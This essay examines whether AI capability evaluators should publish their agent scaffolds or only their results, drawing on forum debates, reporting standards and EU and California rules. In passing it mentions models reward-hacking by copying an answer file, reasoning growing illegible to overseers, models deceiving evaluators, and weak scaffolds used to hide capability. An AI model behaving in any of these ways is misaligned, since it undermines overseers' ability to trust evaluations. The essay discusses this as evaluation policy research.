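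Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, was much less sure that the knowledge would help. He thought evaluations might well create a false sense of security, and he knew of no workable plan for responding to a dangerous result. Detecting a danger doesn't make anyone safer if the company carries on as before.

Soares was answering a 2023 survey by Open Philanthropy, which was about to fund better measurements of what language models can do. Open Philanthropy asked 47 senior people who worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI whether this funding would do more good than harm. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative, and four, including Soares, had no idea. These replies fit Christiano's belief that most safety researchers favour sharing. But the question was about funding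 tests, not publishing scaffolds, and 11 of the 30 said they first felt torn. The survey also wasn't anonymous, and the programme officer who ran it chose the respondents and was married to Christiano, as she disclosed.

These benefits come mostly from publishing the results, not the methods. A minister deciding whether to regulate hacking agents needs to know what the agents can do and how hard the evaluators tried to draw those abilities out, but has no use for the reviewer's prompt.

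### Agents built from readable steps

Christiano also had a reason to welcome better scaffolds. An agent like Auto-GPT pursues a goal through steps that a person can read and judge. At each step, the model is roughly predicting what a sensible person would do, so it tends to avoid actions that people would find unacceptable. A system trained end to end may instead learn any route that produces the rewarded result, such as copying the file of expected fines in the library example.

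A good scaffold also lets a developer reach a given level of capability with a weaker model, which Christiano considers less likely to deceive the people overseeing it. If better scaffolds replaced some of the growth in models, publishing the scaffolds could make AI safer.

Commenting on the essay, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought that sharing information about capabilities was good overall, but he predicted that developers would build agents differently, by training models end to end in complicated environments. He considered this one of the worst ways to build AI that people can check and control. He also doubted that splitting up a task helped much, since he knew of no natural example where it beat a good prompt. Another commenter offered Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, whose creators had shown that its separate parts mattered. Habryka accepted the example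 but still thought a company like OpenAI would rely on reinforcement learning and add only a little scaffolding.

Habryka was largely right about training, since companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning for reasoning and long tasks. Christiano's reply that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference is hard to defend after several years of reasoning models. He was more accurate in predicting, in the same thread, that models trained this way would still break tasks into recognisable pieces and use tools made for people. Claude Code and Codex run ordinary commands and edit ordinary files, and anyone with the record can see what they did.

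It is harder to know whether a model's written reasoning shows why it did those things. In the podcast interview *The most important graph in AI right now*, METR's Beth Barnes agreed with her interviewer that a model rewarded only for right answers could end up reasoning in ways people can't follow. She thought some of the reasoning OpenAI had published in a system card already showed signs of this.

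Commenters under Christiano's essay argued over whether models need to write out their reasoning. One pointed to research in which models struggled to combine even two facts reliably without writing out the intermediate step. Another answered that models get most questions right even when they have to start their answer immediately, so only the hardest questions need visible reasoning. Both could be right, in which case a model would still have to write out its reasoning on the difficult tasks that worry evaluators most. Evaluators could then use that reasoning for as long as training leaves it legible, but few people outside the companies get to read it.

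The argument about readable steps therefore supports publishing some methods and not others. A plain scaffold whose plan and notes anyone can read is the kind Christiano wanted developers to use. Developers can use a large set of automatically graded tasks directly for reinforcement learning, which he hoped they would do less of. One reader concluded from the essay that techniques for training base models are bad to share, while scaffolding, prompting and post-training techniques are fine if they don't add to the model's hidden reasoning. That distinction was fairly clear in 2023, but it is much less clear today because post-training includes so much reinforcement learning.

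### One day now for half a day later

The next part of the case is that improving agents early slows progress later. Suppose companies spend billions on larger models and only millions on agents, although better agents would greatly improve what the models can do. Many easy improvements then remain unmade until investors notice, and developers make them all in a rush, perhaps when the models are already dangerous. Christiano calls this an "overhang". If developers make some of the easy improvements early, fewer remain for later.

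He guessed that speeding up AI by one day now, through better agents, would give back half a day later. He also guessed that a day is worth about twice as much once AI systems are very powerful, because researchers can then study the real dangers and governments take them seriously. If *r* is the number of days returned and *v* is the value of a later day compared with a day now, the net effect of one day's acceleration is

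*N* = −1 + *r* × *v*.

With Christiano's numbers, this is −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0, so speeding up agents would do neither good nor harm. That fits his description of himself as ambivalent. But he was sympathetic to any value of *r* from 0 to 0.9, and said that a later day could often be worth much more than double. The table shows how much the answer depends on these guesses.

| Days returned later (*r*) | Later day worth the same (*v* = 1) | Worth twice as much (*v* = 2) | Worth three times as much (*v* = 3) |
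|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +1.7 |

At *v* = 2, his range for *r* gives results from a loss of one full day to a gain equivalent to 0.8 days. Nobody has measured *v* or *r*. The formula is useful mainly for showing what a disagreement about publication would have to be about.

Some commenters doubted that early work uses up later gains. One pointed out that working on agents now also makes the field better at building them, so it could make faster use of more powerful future models. In a separate forum discussion, a sceptic said that scaffolding might bring a series of boosts and that it was naive to talk of "burning up" the overhang. The other side replied that a series of boosts can still have diminishing returns. Christiano had encountered the view that momentum makes early acceleration permanent. He thought the previous ten years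 of AI suggested otherwise, but didn't claim to have settled the question.

A footnote in the essay matters more today than when he wrote it. If every kind of AI progress sped up by a day, powerful AI would arrive exactly one day sooner, with no later slowdown to offset the speedup. So the average value of *r* over all kinds of progress is zero. It is above average in neglected areas, because later investment would have paid for the same easy improvements, and below average in areas that already get heavy investment.

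Claude Code's revenue shows that agents are no longer neglected, so by Christiano's reasoning *r* should have fallen. If *r* is now 0.2 and *v* is still 2, a day's acceleration loses the equivalent of 0.6 days, and breaking even would require a *v* of 5. That seems unlikely, since *v* compares later days with present ones and AI is already far more powerful than in 2023. Christiano did expect the value of time for policy to double several more times, so *v* could still be high. On balance, though, the timing argument looks weaker than when he made it.

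The heavy investment also reduces the effect of publishing a method. When thousands of engineers already work on agents, one more description of a scaffold might speed the field up by an hour rather than a day. At the same values of *r* and *v*, the loss would be about 36 minutes.

### What developers would have done anyway

Christiano thought that the people most eager to build AI were already pushing so hard that getting a few more people excited would make little difference. They also work with the models every day and know what the models can do, so a public report mostly informs people outside the field. He also doubted that ideas such as step-by-step prompting depended on any one publication, since people had discovered them several times. The evidence on rediscovery suggests that he was probably right about simple methods, but it is less clear that he was right about expensive ones.

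His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were 5 to 10 times as large as the downsides of acceleration.

Even with a ratio that large, describing the methods could do more harm than good, because the ratio applies to the whole package of tasks, results and incidental details about agents. Suppose a full report brings 5 units of benefit and 1 unit of harm, and the results alone account for 90% of the benefit and 30% of the harm (these shares are invented). Describing the methods then adds 0.5 units of benefit and 0.7 units of harm, so the evaluators should publish the results and leave out the methods, even though publishing everything would be far better than publishing nothing. If the full report brings 10 units of benefit instead, the methods add 1 unit of benefit for the same 0.7 units of harm and are worth publishing. Both cases lie within Christiano's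 range.

One commenter on the essay made a similar distinction. They were much less sure than Christiano that speeding up agents was harmless, but thought the value of understanding capabilities justified a good deal of sharing, with great care over anything that might leak "capabilities secrets". Christiano agreed that the two arguments were independent and that either was enough. That is true for publishing test results, but the argument from understanding is much weaker for a scaffold that evaluators could easily leave out of the report. The case for publishing the scaffold has to rest on acceleration being harmless.

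The same commenter worried that companies would compete for the best score on a danger test, and suggested publishing only the highest result on each task without naming the model. ARC Evals replied that it had already done something similar by reporting only how many of its agents completed each task.

Another commenter argued that evaluators should first consider what people would build anyway. In 2023 somebody built ChaosGPT, a version of Auto-GPT instructed to destroy humanity. If people are going to do that anyway, the commenter argued, it is clearly better for an evaluator to try it first, carefully and in a controlled setting, whatever one thinks about overhangs or readable steps. Building a better ChaosGPT than anyone otherwise would is probably a bad idea, and Christiano's other arguments matter only in cases like this one. The commenter admitted that evaluators often can't tell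 beforehand which case they are in.

Public debate may also lean towards publishing, whatever the merits, because opponents can't give their best examples without doing what they object to. Christiano wrote that he knew of no clearly stated case against sharing that addressed considerations like his. In another forum thread, an opponent of research on scaffolds was asked for a detailed case and didn't have one, but said that sharing it publicly would be unwise even if it existed, because a convincing version would have to explain the best ways to build scaffolds. The lack of published examples is therefore only weak evidence that none exist, although nobody can check examples that stay private.

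### Whether a benchmark gives away more than a scaffold

Some researchers have avoided publishing scaffold work for this reason. *Numberwang* (eggsyntax and ncase, 2025) describes a small experiment testing whether language models can do a minimal version of scientific research. A model had to discover a hidden rule about lists of whole numbers. The easiest rule was that each number is larger than the one before. The prompt told the model to think of several quite different hypotheses and look for tests that could disprove them.

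Readers suggested that better scaffolding would raise the scores. One of the experimenters answered that they wanted to measure how well models do science without making them better at it, and especially without publishing how. Showing a model a few examples or doing ordinary fine-tuning seemed acceptable to them, but many rounds of improving a scaffold began to go too far. They didn't expect to beat existing scaffolds by much, but were being careful in case they did.

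A commenter replied that a benchmark, or a good result on one, probably speeds up progress much more than a simple scaffold does, so withholding the scaffold protects the wrong thing. When Sakana AI built a system that could carry out research from start to finish, other developers learned less from its exact scaffold than from the news that a language model could do this at all, if imperfectly. Good results on ARC-AGI and FrontierMath, two difficult reasoning benchmarks, similarly persuaded doubters that letting models reason for longer was worth the money. The commenter thought that only an extraordinarily skilled scaffold designer could do as much harm with a scaffold as with the benchmark it was built for.

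This reply mostly fits what developers have taken up. MLE-bench led to new training environments, while nobody seems to have adopted OpenAI's repairs to AIDE, and the test that inspired Auto-GPT's creator involved agents that performed badly. But the commenter was writing in early 2025, and some harness changes have since made very large differences, as on ARC-AGI-3. Much also depends on whether the leading companies already have private benchmarks as good as the public ones, a question the commenter raised but couldn't answer. If they do, they learn little from a new benchmark, though it could still help everyone else.

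If the reply is right, a team that publishes its tasks and scores but withholds its scaffold has held back the less useful part. Another commenter drew that conclusion and objected to the experiment. They argued that benchmarks such as ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures, gave researchers something to boast about and raise money with, and that a test of scientific reasoning could do the same. The experimenter answered that this argument would count against measuring AI at all, and that nobody could keep a powerful system safe without a solid understanding of what it can do. The commenter didn't have a full solution but suggested looking for tests whose results would be hard to boast about.

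The thread also showed that one team can do little to keep a method from becoming public. While the experimenter was explaining why they wouldn't refine the scaffold, another reader publicly described one that would respond to the model's answers, for instance by asking for more hypotheses when the model had offered only one.

### Defenders need the methods too

People who publish security research usually argue instead that defenders need the same methods as attackers. A hospital can run a flaw-finding scaffold on its own systems and fix the flaws before a criminal finds them. The TU Wien researchers who released their small hacking model made this argument, as did the CTF-Dojo team.

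Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe observe in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that AI researchers borrowed this reasoning from computer security, where disclosing a flaw often favours defenders because the software's maker can write a patch and send it to users. They argue that this doesn't necessarily hold for AI research in general. Publication helps attackers more when they can use the knowledge and wouldn't otherwise have had it. It helps defenders more when they have the resources to look for a solution, and when an effective one exists and is easy to spread.

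Whether publication helps defenders can depend heavily on how widely repairs are installed. In an example with invented numbers, attackers know of 10 unrepaired flaws in a widely used program. An evaluator publishes a scaffold that can find 100, including those 10, and both sides run it. If defenders repair 70 before anyone exploits them, attackers are left with 30 flaws, three times as many as before. If defenders repair 95, attackers have only five. Publication helps defenders here only if they repair more than 90 of the 100. That is much easier in a web browser that updates itself overnight than in hospital equipment that runs for years on old software.

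If the attackers would soon have built the scaffold themselves, withholding it would mostly deprive the hospitals, and even 70 repairs would be much better than none. Defenders also have an advantage when the method is expensive to run, because a large software company can afford far more searching than most criminals, though a well-funded state could probably match the company.

Fields other than software have no equivalent of a patch. A method that makes an AI system more persuasive might help somebody build a detector that warns people about manipulative emails, but it would also help whoever writes the emails, and no update can make readers less susceptible to them. One researcher on AI persuasion agreed, when asked, that improvements beyond a published baseline might have to be shared only with safety organisations. In biology, a defence such as a vaccine can take months or years to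 develop and distribute, so Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions are harder to meet than in software.

This argument is perhaps strongest for evaluators, who are defenders too. A small government institute can avoid under-elicitation by copying another evaluator's scaffold, and it doesn't have to patch anything to benefit. But institutes could get most of this benefit by sharing scaffolds among themselves.

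The argument from defence also leaves out the harm that Christiano was weighing, which is that a rival company could copy a general planning scaffold and have a more capable system sooner. That company wouldn't be attacking anyone, so repairing flaws in hospital software wouldn't prevent the harm.

### What evaluators and companies say

ARC Evals said it was sympathetic to Christiano's arguments, "albeit with weaker confidence", and that opinions varied among its staff. It guessed that a fuller report would do relatively little to advance dangerous capabilities and that most of the people affected would approve of it. Later, as METR, it moved towards his position in practice by publishing much of what it had first held back.

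Later statements say less about acceleration. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a 2024 forum post on how AI companies should run these evaluations, says that explaining the methodology lets outsiders check an evaluation and suggest improvements, and lets other companies adopt it. It weighs these benefits against the risks of revealing dangerous information, especially about weapons, and of solutions ending up in future models' training data. It doesn't mention that other companies might use the methods to build stronger products. Wallace and colleagues likewise weighed openness against the risk of helping attackers.

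Secrecy can also leave safety researchers unprepared. In 2023, another commenter on Christiano's essay noted that the sudden arrival of agents like Auto-GPT had surprised many people working on AI safety, although some researchers had expected it. If safety researchers keep such insights to themselves while everyone else discusses them openly, they may be the last to react. The commenter still favoured keeping most of the existing restrictions for now.

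Companies also have commercial reasons not to publish, and these may apply to safety research too. Tan (2026) suspects that they have an "internal warehouse" of work on making AI behave as intended, which they can never publish because it is too closely tied to their post-training secrets. He suggests that this may be why Anthropic gave so few details about how it shapes Claude's motivations. He is guessing from outside the companies, but if he is right, the secrecy keeps powerful training methods from competitors, which Christiano might welcome, and also keeps safety methods from the companies that may need them most.

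Evaluators can't choose who reads a public report, so a published scaffold reaches careful and reckless companies alike. Someone worried about safety might want methods to pass only from reckless companies to careful ones. Publishing methods may also reduce what companies spend on developing them, because a discovery is worth less to its owner if evaluators are likely to publish something similar. Someone raised this last possibility in a forum discussion of sharing between American companies, but was unsure how far to trust it.

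## Reporting strong elicitation without giving the method away

Evaluators who keep a scaffold secret still have to convince readers that they tested the model hard, but readers can't check a score from a scaffold they can't see. Publishing the scaffold is the simplest proof, because readers can run it, look for mistakes and try to build a better one. If nobody succeeds, the reported score is probably close to the best the model can do with current methods.

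Evaluators can offer other evidence that reveals less about the method. They would probably combine several kinds, since a sceptic can find a gap in any one of them.

### A score on a public benchmark

The 2024 forum post on how companies should run these evaluations, discussed in the last section, calls publishing a scaffold "supererogatory", meaning good but not required, but still asks companies for enough detail to show how powerful and well optimised the scaffold is. A company that keeps its scaffold secret should also prove that it works. It can compare the scaffold with other people's results on a public benchmark such as SWE-bench, or with the strongest relevant public scaffold running the same model.

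Suppose a company tests a new model on 50 private hacking exercises with a secret scaffold. The model solves 14, and the company would delay the release if it solved 25. To show that the scaffold is strong, the company also runs it on a public benchmark of 200 programming tasks. The model solves 144 (72%), while the best result anyone else has published for the same model is 140 (70%).

A score that matches the best public result is useful evidence of strong elicitation, because a scaffold that cut off error messages or ended runs too early would be unlikely to achieve it. Rivals also learn nothing from the score about how the scaffold works.

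A sceptic could still doubt the result. A lead of four tasks could be chance. The model may have seen some of the benchmark's solutions in training, and would then do well in almost any scaffold. The company may have tuned the scaffold to this benchmark, or tried several benchmarks and reported only the best result. The company may also have allowed far more tokens on the programming tasks than on the hacking exercises.

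The two tests might also require different things from a scaffold. If a typical programming task takes half an hour and a hard hacking exercise takes a day, a scaffold that doesn't keep track of progress over long runs could score very well on the benchmark and fail on the exercises. Li and colleagues found that the best harness often depends on the benchmark.

The company can partly address this by publishing both token budgets, choosing a benchmark of long security tasks, and naming it before running the test. But a company that wants to release its model has good reason to do well on the benchmark and little reason to do well on the exercises, and readers can't tell from the two scores whether it worked equally hard on both.

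### The same test with a public scaffold

Comparing two scaffolds on the hacking exercises themselves avoids inferring one skill from another. Suppose the company also runs the model in the best public scaffold, with the same token budget, and the model solves 10 of the 50. Readers then know that, on the exercises that matter for the decision, the secret scaffold did somewhat better than one they could download.

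They still don't know whether 14 is near the model's limit, since both scaffolds could be weak. The company may also have set up the public scaffold badly. The public version of ReAct that METR tested performed very poorly without a few repairs, so a company that skipped such repairs could make its own scaffold look strong by comparison.

The more convincing the comparison is, the more reason it gives rivals to find out how the secret scaffold works. If the secret scaffold solves 30 exercises and the public one solves 10, the secret one is clearly powerful, and rivals will want to know how it works. If it solves only 11, the company has little to hide and might as well report the public scaffold's result, which other people can check.

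### Staff days and token budgets

Evaluators can also report how much work they put in. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological skills and includes invented examples of good reports. In one, six full-time researchers spend eight weeks on elicitation, specialists spend another 120 hours on adversarial prompts, and outside experts advise for 40 hours. The model may write up to 16,384 tokens per response, twice its usual limit, and the evaluators keep the best of five responses.

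Figures like these help rule out careless testing. Readers can also compare them with the effort they expect from an attacker, such as a month's work by one programmer. But they measure effort rather than results. One team may find in a week what another misses in two months, and a team may spend most of its time repairing broken test environments. Staff days are also hard to compare between companies, because measuring the human effort in prompt and scaffold design is an open research question, according to Open Philanthropy.

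Token budgets are more exact, though publishing one also reveals that method. A plot of scores against budgets is better evidence than a single number, because readers can see whether performance was still rising at the largest budget tested.

### A reviewer who sees everything

STREAM, a standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, lets companies keep sensitive details out of a public report without losing marks. The company must give the details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) recommends the same arrangement and suggests that companies may withhold elicitation details because the details could help attackers or have commercial value.

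A reviewer can answer questions that can't be answered from published scores. In the example, the reviewer could confirm that the company used the same scaffold and settings on the benchmark and the exercises, then check the 36 failed runs for easily fixed mistakes. METR did similar work when it reviewed OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss-120b.

Readers who can't see the method have to trust the reviewer's skill and independence. A single reviewer may miss a mistake that a larger group of readers would catch, and a reviewer who depends on the company for future access may hesitate to criticise it. The wording of the reviewer's statement also matters, because "we found the elicitation adequate" is much less informative than "we read every failed run and found two that a longer time limit would have fixed".

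Companies have promised outside reviewers very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria. No company scored above 25% on letting outsiders vet or contribute to its evaluation plans. All twelve scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. Open Philanthropy says that outside evaluators already struggle to get access to models, and that tighter security will make this harder.

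### Sharing with governments and other companies

Evaluators can also share the method with a small group. The forum post suggests that a company with dangerous test material should publish a small part of it and offer more to other AI companies, governments and auditors. Recipients can rerun the tests and use a strong scaffold in their own evaluations. The public learns only that the sharing took place, unless a recipient publishes its opinion.

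Who should receive the method depends on which harm the evaluators fear. Sharing it with other AI companies is fairly safe if they fear criminals, but those companies are the worst recipients if they fear a race to build more capable systems. ARC Evals planned to share some of its unpublished material with AI labs as well as policymakers, which made sense only if the concern was criminals.

A government institute could spread a method between AI companies even though it doesn't compete with them. An institute that learns a scaffold from one company may use it to test another company's model, then give that second company the transcripts to explain the score. A nondisclosure agreement would have to cover this case.

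Outside evaluators may also reveal a method to the company whose model they are testing. If they run the model through the company's service, their scaffold sends every prompt to the company's servers, including any they leave out of their report. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, partly addresses this. Companies that sign it agree to use independent evaluators' results only to assess and reduce serious risks, and not to train models on the test inputs or outputs without permission.

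### Publishing later, or publishing a simpler agent

Evaluators can publish the scores now and the scaffold later. If a developer would have found the method by itself after *T* months, and the evaluators wait *D* months, its counterfactual gain falls from Δ × *T* to

*G* = Δ × (*T* − *D*),

or to zero if *D* is longer than *T*. In the earlier example, the leading laboratory would have needed two months and the weaker developer six. Waiting three months reduces the laboratory's gain from 16 point-months to zero and the weaker developer's from 180 to 90. The delay therefore removes the benefit for developers who were close to finding the method anyway, and only part of it for those who were far behind.

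But people need to judge the evaluation when the company decides whether to release the model, because three months later the model may already have millions of users. A late check can still improve the next decision, and evaluators have a reason to build their scaffold carefully if they know readers will eventually see it.

Under the European Commission's code, a company can normally delay publication of outside evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days. It can delay longer only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

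A third option is to publish only the simpler agents, as METR did in March 2024. Readers can run a simple agent, confirm its score and check that the tasks and grader work, but they can't tell how good the stronger agent was. This may be enough when the model is far below the danger threshold. Suppose the threshold is 25 of the 50 hacking exercises. If the public agent solves two, the stronger agent would have to do far better to change the decision, but if it solves 18, the decision could easily depend on the stronger agent.

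The forum post similarly accepts weak elicitation when the safety margin is wide enough, but warns that the gap between decent and excellent elicitation can be large and unpredictable. The European code also tells companies to allow for under-elicitation when setting safety margins. As models get closer to the thresholds, fewer evaluators will be able to rely on publishing a simple agent.

### Pressure to say more

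Reporting standards and ratings push companies to disclose their methods. One such standard, STREAM, has 28 criteria, three of them about elicitation. For partial credit, a report must list the methods used in each evaluation, including prompts, repeated attempts, tools and scaffolds. For full credit, it must describe them in much more detail, with the token limits, the data used in any fine-tuning and, if possible, examples of the prompts.

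Rivals could use many of these details. A company that wants full credit must publish much of its method, have an outsider vouch for the sensitive parts, or use a scaffold that is already public. Under STREAM, a company that uses an open-source scaffold, such as the ReAct agent in Inspect, only has to name it, which gives rivals almost nothing new. However, the standard rates only the reporting, so a company could get full credit for accurately describing a weak test.

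Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three of the most detailed public reports available in 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. None described its elicitation fully enough for full credit. The sample was small, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting had generally become more detailed over time.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared reports on eight companies' models. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave some account of their elicitation, while Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud gave none. Google DeepMind reported the number of attempts and the time limits for some tests. OpenAI said it had used custom training, scaffolds and prompts where relevant, but did not say in which evaluations.

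Stelling and colleagues rated what companies promise to do, not what they report afterwards. One criterion was whether a company justifies its elicitation methods as thorough enough to match realistic attackers. OpenAI scored 90% on it, Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, and five companies zero. OpenAI earned its score by outlining several strategies, so a company can do well on this criterion without revealing a scaffold. But a high score for promises isn't enough, since readers of OpenAI's GPT-5 report couldn't match the methods to the tests.

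### What the European code requires

The Commission released its code on July 10, 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The safety section applies only to the most capable models. Its drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet its obligations, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

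According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state-of-the-art. These methods must minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model, and match the abilities of likely attackers and the model's expected use.

Signatories must also send the EU's AI Office a report before they put a model on the market. The report must explain how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation and how they elicited the model's abilities. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Samples from an agent's runs could reveal much of its scaffold, but they go to a regulator, which is much like the independent reviewer STREAM recommends.

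The code lets companies withhold some information even from the regulator. Companies attach outside evaluators' reports only as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. Smaller companies may give less detail if they lack the staff. The Commission can take enforcement action, such as requesting information or access to a model, from August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

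### What California requires

California's SB 53 requires more publication but less detail about methods. The governor signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). AGORA, a collection of AI laws, has an unofficial copy of the text (*California SB 53*, 2025). The strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

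These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. These duties don't specifically require companies to describe their elicitation methods, so a company could often leave its scaffold out of the summary without redacting anything.

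Under the law, a company may redact a document only as needed to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A secret scaffold could plausibly count as a trade secret. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, so readers can at least see that something is missing. It must also keep the full version for five years.

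The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. A company that made little effort to test a model but claimed to have tested it as hard as it could might break this rule. This makes a company's unsupported claims slightly more credible, although proving them false could require records that outsiders can't see.

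Requiring companies to follow their published frameworks may discourage them from making precise promises. Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, but say it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company's lawyers may prefer a promise of "appropriate" elicitation because it is much harder to clearly break than a promise of eight weeks of elicitation. The raters, however, mark companies down for such vague language.

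### What rivals learn without the method

A company that reports its results but withholds its scaffold still reveals that the scaffold exists. In the example, the company publishes no design, but rivals learn that a better scaffold lets the same model solve 14 exercises instead of 10. In Bostrom's terms, this is a demonstration, like Booz Allen's claim about its attack harness, and it gives rivals a reason to start looking for a better scaffold themselves.

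The company could try to hide the gap by reporting only the score of 14. But if the exercises are public, anyone who can rent the model can run it on them in an ordinary scaffold, get 10, and work out that the company has a better method. Keeping the exercises private prevents this, but it also prevents readers from checking the score.

Withholding the scaffold probably gains the company little time if the improvement comes from a running plan, an idea rivals might soon have too. It gains more time if the improvement comes from something like a reward model trained on thousands of human ratings. Readers would also find a reward model harder to judge from a brief description than a running plan.

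### Mistakes that outsiders can't find

Secrecy makes weak testing harder to detect. The forum post gives the example of CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests from Meta. Researchers on Google's Project Naptime noticed that Meta had not attempted elicitation. They applied basic techniques and raised performance from 5% to 100% on one class of tests. If Meta had kept both its tests and its methods private, other researchers could not have found this error.

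The post's writer also made a mistake that fuller reports would have prevented. He had recorded that Anthropic used chain-of-thought prompting in its evaluations, based on hints in the company's documents and conversations with its staff. Anthropic later said that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting or choosing the best of several answers, though it believed this had made little difference. The writer missed this despite his close study of the reports and his conversations with staff, so an ordinary reader would have had little chance of noticing it.

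Some errors come from the test itself. Reed and colleagues describe a virology test on which OpenAI reported the same score, 59%, for o3 and its predecessor o1. OpenAI had used an easier format, where the model picks one correct answer. The test's makers later ran both models in their recommended format, which requires the model to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, so readers could see one possible reason for the tie.

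Secrecy also makes deliberate deception easier. McCaslin and colleagues compare the danger to Volkswagen's manipulation of diesel emissions tests. An AI company could get a low score without falsifying any results, by giving a capable model a poor scaffold and calling the scaffold confidential.
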